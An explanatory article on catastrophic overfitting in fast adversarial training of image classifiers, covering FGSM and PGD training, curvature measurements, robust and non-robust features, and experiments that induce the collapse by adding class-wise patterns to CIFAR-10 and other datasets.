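# Data-feature and decision-boundary explanations of catastrophic overfitting

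## What is catastrophic overfitting?

Catastrophic overfitting (CO) is a failure of low-compute methods for training image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks. The network first becomes moderately robust. Then, within a few training iterations, it loses all resistance to strong attacks, while its accuracy against the weak attack used in training stays high. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) identified and named CO in *Fast is better than free*, and Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still call it a central obstacle to the fast training of robust networks.

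### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define this formally for an image x that the classifier assigns to its true class c. An altered image z is adversarial if it is a valid image within distance ε of x and the classifier's top-scoring class for z is not c. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most work on catastrophic overfitting measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most eight levels, which people hardly notice.

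Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

Here f with subscript θ is the network, (x, y) is an image with its label drawn from the data distribution D, and δ is the perturbation. The outer minimisation is training as usual. The inner maximisation computes the optimal perturbation, which is NP-hard for a deep network, so every practical method approximates it, and the methods differ in how much computation they use.

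The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It replaces the loss around x with its tangent plane:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\, g_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The first term does not depend on δ. The second is a sum over pixel values, and the budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can settle each pixel without regard to the others: move it by the full ε, in whichever direction the sign of gᵢ gives. The solution is therefore

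$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

and it costs one gradient computation. If the loss really is a plane within the budget, a property called local linearity, no allowed perturbation does better. If the loss bends, that guarantee is gone.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

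$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta^{t} + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}), y))\big)$$

The operator Π clips each coordinate back into the budget. PGD-10 takes ten steps. PGD can follow a curved loss surface, so it finds perturbations that FGSM misses, but an attack of N steps makes training roughly N times slower than standard training. Actual running times differ somewhat less. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, training a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes) took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and about 7,000 with PGD.

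Before 2020, most researchers had dismissed FGSM training. Wong and colleagues revived it with a small change called RS-FGSM, which starts from a random point inside the perturbation budget, takes one gradient-sign step, and clips the result. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the random start alone raised accuracy against PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. A step slightly longer than the budget (10/255) raised it to 46.06%, about the level of much slower methods, but with a step of 16/255 accuracy was again 0.00%.

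Researchers also use AutoAttack, mainly for testing. Croce and Hein built it because PGD on its own can make a network look more robust than it is. PGD's fixed step size may not suit the network, and when the network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can round to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to step in. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD, which set their own step sizes and use different losses, with two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack, all at fixed settings. For all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported.

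### The collapse

Researchers studying catastrophic overfitting describe a trained network by its clean accuracy, measured on unmodified images, and its robust accuracy, measured on images perturbed by a stated multi-step attack. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) gives a baseline for CIFAR-10.

| Training attack | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
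|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 85.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 80.9% | 50.6% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 68.0% | 29.2% |

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a network during FGSM training at ε = 8/255. Until about epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), FGSM training worked as intended, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above that under FGSM. Then accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

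*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes the collapse as overfitting to the weaker attack, FGSM. The paper found the same jump in FGSM accuracy on test images as on training images, so the term does not mean that the network has memorised its training set. Catastrophic overfitting also differs from "robust overfitting", the slow decline in test robustness when adversarial training of any kind runs too long.

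Any explanation of CO has to cover the following facts.

- The collapse is sudden. Robustness that took many epochs to build disappears within one or a few, and it rarely comes back by itself.
- Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy rise while it happens. By the measure that training optimises, the network is improving.
- PGD accuracy goes to zero or close to it, on the training images too.
- Larger budgets make it likelier. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255, with 0% robust accuracy at 10/255.
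- Enough attack steps prevent it. Two steps are not always enough, since training with two-step PGD also collapsed at the larger budgets, while ten-step training held throughout the range they tried.

Training length also matters. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it. The pattern also has exceptions. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that RS-FGSM collapsed after three epochs at ε = 6/255 while plain FGSM did not. They could not repeat that run over several random seeds, so the result may be a fluke.

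Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness. Wong and colleagues kept 38.86% robust accuracy this way, but clean accuracy was only 71.14%. Early stopping also affects published results. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint that does best against PGD-10 on held-out images, so their table lists 43.0% accuracy against that attack for FGSM training at 8/255. A network trained to the end would usually score zero.

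### The corner conjecture

The first proposed cause was a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by +ε or −ε, so its perturbations lie at the corners of the cube of allowed perturbations. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network learns to be robust only at those corners. As some evidence for this, they found that the PGD perturbations that fooled a collapsed network lay further inside the cube than those found against a healthy one. A random start spreads the training examples into the interior, which would explain why RS-FGSM works.

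Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but moving every finished perturbation to a corner, so that no training example came from the interior. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, a difference well within the variation between random seeds. Training only on corners therefore does no harm if an iterative search picks the corner.

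They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a tangent plane approximates the loss better over shorter distances. FGSM with no randomness and a reduced step of 7/255 did about as well as RS-FGSM (45.35% against 45.60%, both with early stopping). But this explanation is also incomplete. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point to later work by de Jorge and others, whose noise-augmented variant, N-FGSM, avoids the collapse while using larger perturbations.

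### The curvature account, and what it leaves open

The 2020 work's link between catastrophic overfitting and local linearity has held up. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. The value is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly at right angles. During the collapse it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. At that point the gradient at the image carries almost no information about the loss elsewhere within the budget, so the FGSM step lands where the loss is not high. Training on such points no longer makes the network more robust. PGD, which recomputes its direction at each step, still finds nearby points where the network fails.

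An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion supports this. They added GradAlign, a penalty on misaligned gradients, to the training loss. FGSM training then avoided the collapse at every perturbation budget they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs, though each run took about three times as long. Keeping the loss close to linear is therefore enough to prevent CO in these settings. Other groups have since also reported that the loss becomes less linear when CO occurs. They often measure this as curvature, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input).

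None of this explains why the network becomes strongly non-linear in the first place. Gradient alignment starts high, at about 0.85 in a freshly initialised ResNet-18, so something that happens during training must lower it. In a toy network with a single layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. Setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify particular filters responsible. The timing does not help much either, because the loss of linearity and the failure of FGSM appear in the same epoch, and separating them takes batch-by-batch measurements. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues noted that no earlier work had identified what makes the network strongly non-linear. Some researchers have looked for the cause in distortions of the decision boundary, others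 in the data.

### Robust and non-robust features

The search in the data relies on a distinction from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

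$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if a correlation remains after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose that a set of cat and dog photographs contains a faint pattern: certain pixels are two levels brighter in every cat picture and two levels darker in every dog picture. A classifier could predict the label perfectly from this pattern. The pattern is a non-robust feature, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 needs to change each pixel by only four levels to turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern. The shape of an ear that stands out from its background by a hundred levels is more robust, because a shift of eight levels cannot remove it.

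Real photographs also contain faint features, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from them. They assigned each CIFAR-10 image a random target class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network classified it as that class, and relabelled it to match. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a fresh network trained on it reached 63.3% accuracy on the unmodified test set, where guessing gives 10%. In a harder version, they mapped each class to its own fixed wrong class, so that the robust features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

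Researchers dispute how much of adversarial vulnerability this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots of one trained network rather than any feature of the data. They constructed examples that fool one network but transfer poorly to others trained identically, then applied the random crops, flips and colour changes used in training. The network then classified about 86% of these examples correctly, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD examples. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed for other causes. The definitions still hold, because they only describe what an attacker can do to a correlation, but not every loss of robustness necessarily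 involves a feature.

The distinction between robust and non-robust features matters for CO because an effective attack reverses the non-robust ones, which raises the training loss of a network that relies on them. Once FGSM stops finding the damaging perturbations, relying on non-robust features no longer raises the loss. Nobody can list the robust and non-robust features of a real photograph collection, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran their main experiments on images to which they had added a feature of known strength.

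## Can it be induced by adding a feature to the data?

Adding a feature to the data can induce catastrophic overfitting, at least on standard image datasets. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took settings where FGSM training does not collapse and added a faint pattern to every image, with a different pattern for each class. Robust accuracy fell to zero, even though the network, attack and training schedule were unchanged. The experiment first appeared in a workshop paper, *Catastrophic overfitting is a bug but also a feature* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022), and a 2023 journal version added more datasets and a larger network.

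### Why change the data

When a training run collapses, many things change within about an epoch. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argued that observation alone could not separate the role of the data's properties from those of the attack's effectiveness and the training dynamics. They wanted to induce the collapse by changing one thing in a setting where it would not otherwise occur.

In these experiments, FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 collapses at ε = 8/255 but not at 4/255 or 6/255. The smaller budgets were therefore chosen because any collapse there would have to come from the change to the data.

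Their hypothesis was about features that are easy to learn and predict the label well but are not enough for robust classification. They could not isolate such features in real photographs, so they added one of their own.

### The injected dataset

For each image x with label y, they constructed a new image

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

where v(y) is a fixed pattern for class y and β is its strength. Every cat picture receives the same pattern, every dog picture receives another, and the labels stay as they were.

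The patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues took low-frequency waves, which look like broad stripes or patches, and kept only the sign at each pixel, so every entry of v(y) is +1 or −1. At β = 8/255, the pattern raises or lowers every pixel value by eight levels.

The authors chose low-frequency patterns because natural photographs have a lot of low-frequency content, and they wanted the patterns to interact with what is already in the picture. Taking the sign gives the pattern the same shape as an FGSM perturbation, which also moves pixel values up or down by a fixed amount. This puts β and ε on the same scale, since the pattern changes each pixel value by β and the attacker may change it by up to ε.

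The added feature matches the label on every image, and a linear classifier can use it to predict the label once β is large enough. Test images contain the feature too, so a network that used nothing else could still have perfect clean accuracy. In "unlearnable" datasets, by contrast, similar class-wise patterns are added only to the training images, so that a network trained on them does badly on images without them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, liken catastrophic overfitting in general to learning from such data.

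In the main experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a PreActResNet18 for 30 epochs on versions of CIFAR-10 with different values of β. They used plain FGSM with a step equal to ε, and the cyclic learning-rate schedule that Wong and colleagues introduced for fast adversarial training. They ran each setting with three random seeds. To measure robust accuracy, they used PGD with 50 steps of size 2/255 and 10 random restarts, a much stronger test than the PGD-10 common in this literature.

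### What happened as the pattern grew stronger

They varied β from 0, which is the original CIFAR-10, up to 25/255, at four perturbation budgets.

| Budget ε | β far below ε | β near ε | β far above ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Robust accuracy as on the original images | No collapse | High robust accuracy |
| 4/255 and 6/255 | Robust accuracy as on the original images | Collapse to 0% | High robust accuracy |
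| 8/255 | Collapse at most values of β, and also with no pattern | | |

The important results are those at 4/255 and 6/255. A weak pattern barely changes clean or robust accuracy. A very strong pattern makes the task easy, because it is too large for the attacker to remove and the network can classify by it alone. At ε = 6/255 and β = 20/255, both clean and robust accuracy on the injected images are almost perfect.

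Training collapses between these extremes. At ε = 6/255 and β = 8/255, the network gains robustness for about ten epochs and then loses all of it. Clean accuracy rises to nearly 100% once β exceeds ε, whether or not the network is robust, so it can't be used to detect the collapse.

Training collapses over a range of β centred roughly on ε. The workshop paper describes this range as β ≈ ε in the text and as β "slightly larger than" ε in the caption to the main results.

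At ε = 2/255 there is no such range. Robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy, but both increase as the pattern gets stronger. At ε = 8/255 the experiment cannot show much, because training on the original images already collapses.

Whether training collapses depends on how strong the added pattern is relative to the attacker's budget. The effect disappears again at high β, which rules out some simple explanations. If adding any artificial pattern to photographs upset FGSM training, stronger patterns should upset it more. If training collapsed because the task had become too easy, it should also collapse at β = 20/255, where the task is easiest.

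### When is the pattern accurate but fragile?

A calculation in the paper's appendix shows why a feature can be reliable on clean images but fail under attack. It uses two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and measures perturbations by their Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) rather than by the largest change to any pixel.

Let each original image x have length 1, and let u be a pattern, also of length 1. The experimenter adds βu to images of the positive class and subtracts it from images of the negative class:

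$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta y u$$

Now take a linear classifier that looks only at the pattern. It computes the score u·x̃ and predicts the class from the sign. Because u has length 1, the score is

$$u \cdot \tilde{x} = u \cdot x + \beta y$$

The term βy always has the correct sign. The term u·x is the amount of the pattern already in the original image, and it can have either sign. Let the interaction coefficient γ be the largest absolute value that u·x can take. If γ = 0, the original images contain none of the pattern.

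In the worst case, the original image shifts the score by γ in the wrong direction, which leaves a margin of β − γ on the correct side.

- The classifier is right on every clean image if β > γ.
- It stays right under every perturbation of length up to ε if β ≥ ε + γ. The score is also the distance to the decision boundary, so an attacker has to move the worst-placed image by β − γ to change its class.

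Suppose ε = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. These numbers are in the toy problem's units and do not correspond to pixel levels.

| β | Worst margin on clean images (β − γ) | Worst margin after the attack (β − γ − ε) | The pattern on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | Not reliable even on clean images |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 | Accurate but fragile |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Accurate and robust |

At β = 0.2, an image's own content can outweigh the pattern, so a classifier can't be perfect using the pattern alone. At β = 0.8, a classifier that uses only the pattern makes no mistakes on clean images, but an attacker can push some of them across the boundary. It would need more information from the original picture to classify those images robustly. At β = 1.0, the pattern alone is enough for robust classification.

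At β = 0.8, the added pattern is stronger than the attacker's budget of 0.6 but still fragile. A strength of 0.6 would be enough if the pattern did not interact with the original images, but they reduce the margin by 0.3, so the required strength is 0.9.

### The same calculation for pixel budgets

The main experiments limit the change to each pixel rather than the total length, but a similar calculation works there. Let v and w be the ±1 patterns of two classes, and suppose that they differ at m pixel values. A linear classifier can decide between the two classes by checking which pattern the image matches better, using the score (v − w)·x̃. For an image of the class with pattern v, the added pattern contributes 2mβ to this score. An attacker who moves each of the m differing values by ε towards w takes away 2mε. What remains is

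$$(v-w)\cdot x + 2m(\beta - \epsilon)$$

The pattern therefore has an effective strength of β − ε under attack. At a budget of ε = 6/255, the three values of β that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues chose to represent the three regimes give the following effective strengths.

- A pattern of strength 2/255 has an effective strength of −4/255. The attacker can do more than erase it: the attacked image matches the wrong class's pattern better.
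- A pattern of strength 8/255 keeps 2/255. It still points to the right class, but so weakly that the photograph's own content can drown it out.
- A pattern of strength 20/255 keeps 14/255, which is usually more than the photograph can cancel.

This fits the observation that training collapses when β is near or just above ε. It also shows that "non-robust" means something slightly different here than in Ilyas and colleagues' definition. They would normally count a pattern with β just above ε as robustly useful, because its average correlation with the label stays positive under attack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call it non-robust because it is not enough on its own to classify every image correctly under attack.

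The two calculations identify the strengths at which a network needs something besides the pattern. They don't explain why a deep network then loses its robustness under FGSM training, because FGSM already finds the worst perturbation against a linear classifier. Explaining the collapse requires understanding how the deep network combines the pattern with the rest of the image.

### Other datasets, patterns and norms

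Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment in several other settings, because the effect might have depended on the particular dataset or patterns they first used. In each setting, they chose a budget at which FGSM training on the original images was stable.

| Dataset and norm | Patterns | ε with the pattern | Where training collapsed | ε at which the original data collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
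| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Low-frequency | 4/255 and 6/255 | β near or slightly above ε | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Random | 6/255 | β near ε | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Low-frequency | 5/255 | β slightly below ε | 6/255 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | Low-frequency | 4/255 | β near ε | 6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | One per class, length 1 | 1.5 | β near ε | about 2 |

CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10 but in a hundred classes, so the CIFAR-100 experiments used the hundred lowest-frequency patterns. SVHN consists of house numbers photographed from the street, with ten classes, one for each digit. Training on SVHN lasted 15 epochs instead of 30.

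Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used random patterns to test whether low frequencies are essential. They generated ten random vectors, took the sign of each entry, and assigned one vector to each class, with a new set of vectors for each of the three seeds. Training again collapsed when β was near ε, so the added feature doesn't need the stripes and patches of the cosine waves or any other particular shape.

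The CIFAR-100 result fits the pixel calculation less well, because the collapse occurs with β slightly below ε. At that value, an attack would reverse the pattern for a linear classifier that used only the pattern. A deep network can combine the pattern with other parts of the image in many ways, so the calculation is only a rough guide to which values of β cause collapse.

For the ℓ2 norm, the training attack was the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes one step along the gradient itself rather than its sign. Training collapsed at ε = 1.5 but not at ε = 1, over the same range of β. A budget of 1.5 is larger than most work on ℓ2 attacks uses and, by the authors' estimate, is about as large as an ℓ∞ perturbation of 7/255. By the same conversion, a budget of 1 corresponds to between 4/255 and 5/255. The ℓ∞ experiments collapsed in that range, so the pattern seems to have had less effect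 under the ℓ2 norm.

The journal version also reports the effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet-100, two reduced versions of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10, and with a WideResNet, which has many more channels per layer than the PreActResNet18. The effect is therefore not limited to very small images or to one architecture.

### How far can the measurements be trusted?

The workshop paper measures robust accuracy only with PGD. Its figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because PGD may have missed perturbations that cause misclassification.

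PGD with too few steps can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. After the collapse, robust accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD, but PGD-10 broke the network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used 50 steps and 10 restarts, which makes such an error much less likely.

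A robust accuracy of 0% under PGD would still be 0% under a stronger attack, so the evidence for the collapses is conclusive. The high robust accuracies at large β are less certain where only PGD supports them, though the linear calculation gives an independent reason to expect real robustness there.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

The experiment gives good evidence that a change to the data can trigger catastrophic overfitting (CO) by itself, because the runs with and without the pattern used the same photographs, network, attack, budget and schedule. The runs were repeated over three seeds, and the effect appeared in several datasets. Changing β also turned it on and off. Few of the other proposed causes of CO have been tested this directly.

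The pattern induced collapse only when the budget was large enough. In every row of the table of replications, the budget was between one half and five sixths of a budget at which the original data already collapse. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and at ε = 1 under the ℓ2 norm, none of the pattern strengths tested caused collapse. This suggests that the pattern lowers the budget at which FGSM training fails, and that it can lower it by about half on CIFAR-10. The journal abstract similarly states that the collapse can occur at much smaller values of ε than researchers had seen before.

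The results also do not show that ordinary collapses have the same cause. FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 collapses at 8/255, as Pan's runs again confirm. Something in the original images might have the same effect as the planted pattern, but the pattern is identical in every image of a class and always predicts the label, while natural features vary between images and are sometimes wrong. A feature that is sufficient to cause collapse in an experiment may therefore be rare or absent in ordinary data.

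The wording of the claims changed between the two versions. The workshop paper says that its interventions "establish a causal link" between the structure of the data and the onset of CO. It says in one place that CO "can be" a consequence of the interaction between features, and in another that it "is" one. The journal version refers only to a link, and its title says that CO "can be induced", which is the claim the injected data support. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues still considered CO to lack a systematic explanation.

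## Why would a planted feature make robustness collapse?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain the induced collapse as a chain of events. The added pattern is easy to learn but not robust on its own, so adversarial training leads the network to combine it with the content of the photographs. This makes the loss surface more curved, until FGSM no longer finds damaging perturbations and the network can lower its training loss by relying on the pattern alone. They tested most of these steps on CIFAR-10 with a pattern of strength β = 8/255 and a budget of ε = 6/255, where FGSM training collapses and PGD training does not.

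### Which features does the network use?

An image in the injected dataset carries two clues to its label, the pattern and the photograph. Both point to the same class, so accuracy on these images does not reveal which clue a network uses. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore tested each network on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set:

- injected images, where each picture has the pattern of its own class
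- original images, which have no pattern
- images with swapped patterns, where each picture has the pattern of another class (every cat picture might have the dog pattern, and every dog picture the ship pattern).

The correct answer is always the class of the photograph. A network that uses only the photograph should do equally well on all three sets. A network that uses only the pattern should be nearly perfect on the injected images, guess on the original ones (10% accuracy), and score close to 0% on those with swapped patterns, because the pattern always indicates the wrong class. A network that uses both should do best when they agree, worse when the pattern is missing, and still better than guessing when they conflict.

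They trained the same architecture on the injected images in three ways: standard training, PGD training with ten steps, and FGSM training.

| Training | Injected images | Original images | Swapped patterns | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nearly perfect clean accuracy, no robustness | Close to guessing | Close to 0% | Pattern only |
| PGD | Higher than on the original images | Above guessing | Above guessing | Pattern and photograph |
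| FGSM, before the collapse | As with PGD | As with PGD | As with PGD | Pattern and photograph |
| FGSM, after the collapse | High clean accuracy, 0% robust accuracy | Falls | Falls | Pattern only |

Standard training and PGD training used the same images, so the attack made the network use the photographs. The pattern alone predicts every label on clean images, but not on attacked ones.

At first, FGSM training had the same effect as PGD training. Then, around epoch 8 according to the journal version and epoch 10 according to the workshop paper, accuracy dropped on both the original images and those with swapped patterns, with and without an attack. From then on, the network behaved like one trained without attacks.

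The workshop paper repeated these tests after FGSM training with a weaker and a stronger pattern. At β = 2/255, accuracy was the same on all three test sets, so the network mainly used the photographs. At β = 20/255, accuracy with swapped patterns was close to 0%, so the network mainly used the pattern. The stronger pattern survives the attack, so relying on it and ignoring the photographs is not in itself a failure.

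The journal version also includes a test on the patterns without the underlying photographs. That test used ε = 4/255 and β = 6/255, so its results do not apply to the run in the table.

Two other groups found similar changes in networks trained on images without an added pattern. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) compared networks by their kernels, which describe how a weight update made for one example changes the output on another. FGSM-trained networks had kernels similar to those of networks with standard training and quite different from those of PGD-trained networks. The paper concludes that the collapsed network depends on non-robust features, but calls the root cause unclear. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) studied features shared by several classes and found that a collapsed network had lost almost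 all the shared features it had learned earlier. Both results fit a return to simpler features, but neither study could separate an easy feature from the rest of the image, as experiments with injected features can.

### Why does curvature matter for the two attacks?

The three test sets reveal that the network changes which features it uses, but not what allows the change. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the answer in the curvature of the loss surface. Close to an image, the loss under a perturbation δ is approximately

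$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. FGSM ignores the last term, which measures curvature, so it can go wrong when that term is large.

This also explains why the two kinds of training affect curvature differently. When the loss curves upwards near an image, PGD can follow the slope to a point where the loss is high. Training then lowers the loss at that point, which tends to flatten the surface. Earlier work had found that PGD training restrains curvature in this way. FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point given by the initial gradient, so the surface can bend elsewhere without raising the training loss.

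To measure curvature, they took the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian for each of 100 training images, using the same images throughout training, and averaged the results. This eigenvalue measures how fast the gradient changes along the direction in which the loss bends upwards most sharply. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so its full Hessian would have more than nine million entries. To avoid computing them all, they compared gradients on either side of an image and applied the Lanczos algorithm, a standard method for estimating the largest eigenvalues.

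Curvature rose steeply in the early epochs under both PGD and FGSM training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, and it jumped at the collapse, just as accuracy against the training attack reached its maximum. By the end, curvature was about 100 times as high under FGSM as under PGD.

The early rise also occurs in PGD training, which ends with a robust network, so it can't be a malfunction specific to FGSM. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that the rise is part of learning to be robust, and that FGSM training, unlike PGD training, can't stop it.

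Changing the strength of the pattern also changed the curvature. Under FGSM training at the same budget, curvature rose and then steadied at β = 2/255, exploded at β = 8/255, and increased much less at β = 20/255, where the network could rely on the pattern. The rise at 2/255 shows that learning from photographs increases curvature even when the network makes little use of the pattern. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues saw a similar rise on unmodified CIFAR-10.

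### Can robustness require a more complex classifier?

They explain the early rise by arguing that the network has to become more non-linear to combine the pattern with the photograph. To support this, they prove a theorem (Theorem 1 in both versions) about artificial problems in which an accurate classifier can be very simple but a robust one has to be more complex.

A small dataset illustrates this kind of problem. Each example consists of a number, a, and two bits. The bits have odd parity if exactly one of them is 1, and even parity otherwise. The label is 1 if a is above 0.4 and 0 if it is below, regardless of the bits. The examples fall into four equally common groups.

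| Label | Range of a | Parity of the bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Odd |
| 0 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Even |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Odd |
| 1 | 0.6 to 0.7 | Even |

A classifier that checks whether a is above 0.4 makes no mistakes on clean examples. But if an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, an example with a = 0.42 and label 1 can be moved to a = 0.32, where the classifier predicts 0. The same kind of attack works on every example in the two middle groups, which make up half of the data. The threshold is accurate but fragile, like the pattern at β = 8/255.

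The bits are robust because a classifier can round a bit back to 1 if it is moved to 0.9. But their parity alone does not help predict the label, because half the examples with each label have odd parity.

A robust classifier has to use both, by letting the parity decide where to put the threshold:

- If the parity is even, examples with label 0 have a between 0.3 and 0.4, and examples with label 1 have a between 0.6 and 0.7. The threshold should be at 0.5.
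- If the parity is odd, the two ranges are 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.5. The threshold should be at 0.3.

Each threshold is at least 0.1 from every example it has to classify, so the attacker can't push any example across it, though examples at the edge of a range can just reach it. For instance, the example with a = 0.42 has odd parity. Lowering a to 0.32 leaves it above the threshold of 0.3, so the answer is still 1.

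A linear classifier can't do this because it adds up a weight for each bit, so each bit shifts the threshold by a fixed amount. Starting from 00, turning on either bit has to lower the threshold by 0.2. Turning on both would then lower it by 0.4, but 11 has even parity, so its threshold should be back at 0.5.

The theorem generalises this to a parity of k bits hidden among p bits, where the learner does not know which k bits count. A linear threshold on a single coordinate is enough for clean accuracy, and an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier. That classifier has non-linearity of degree k, meaning that no polynomial of lower degree can represent it. The construction shows that a robust classifier may need features that are unnecessary for accuracy, and that it may have to combine them in a complicated way. (The written proof leaves some slack around the thresholds, so its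 argument covers the outer groups only against attacks somewhat smaller than ε.)

The theorem does not cover how a neural network behaves under FGSM training. Its learning algorithm sorts the examples to find the threshold, keeps those close to it, and solves a system of equations to find the relevant bits. The algorithm uses neither gradient descent nor FGSM, and nothing in it would make a learner switch away from a robust classifier after finding one.

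The theorem's notion of non-linearity also differs from the curvature measured in the experiments. The degree of a polynomial describes how complicated a classifier is over the whole input space, while the Hessian describes the curvature of the loss near an image. The theorem's robust classifier has a high degree, yet its output is constant within the budget around an example. So even if robustness requires a more complex classifier, the loss need not curve inside the budget, and that part of the explanation depends on the experiments.

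### What happens when the pattern and photographs do not overlap?

The most important of these experiments removes the reason for combining the two kinds of feature. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues first subtracted from every photograph whatever it already contained of the ten patterns, and then added the pattern for its class as before:

$$\tilde{x}^{\perp} = P(x) + \beta\, v(y)$$

P is the projection that makes a photograph orthogonal to all the patterns. In the pixel calculation for a linear classifier, it sets the photograph's own term, (v − w)·x, to zero. The remaining term, 2m(β − ε), is positive for every image if β is above ε and negative for every image if β is below it. So there is no longer any strength at which the pattern gives the right label for some attacked images and the wrong label for others.

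In training, the network accordingly used only the photographs when β was below ε and only the pattern when β was above ε. At β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD training. The workshop paper tested budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 with pattern strengths up to about 10/255, and found no collapse in any configuration.

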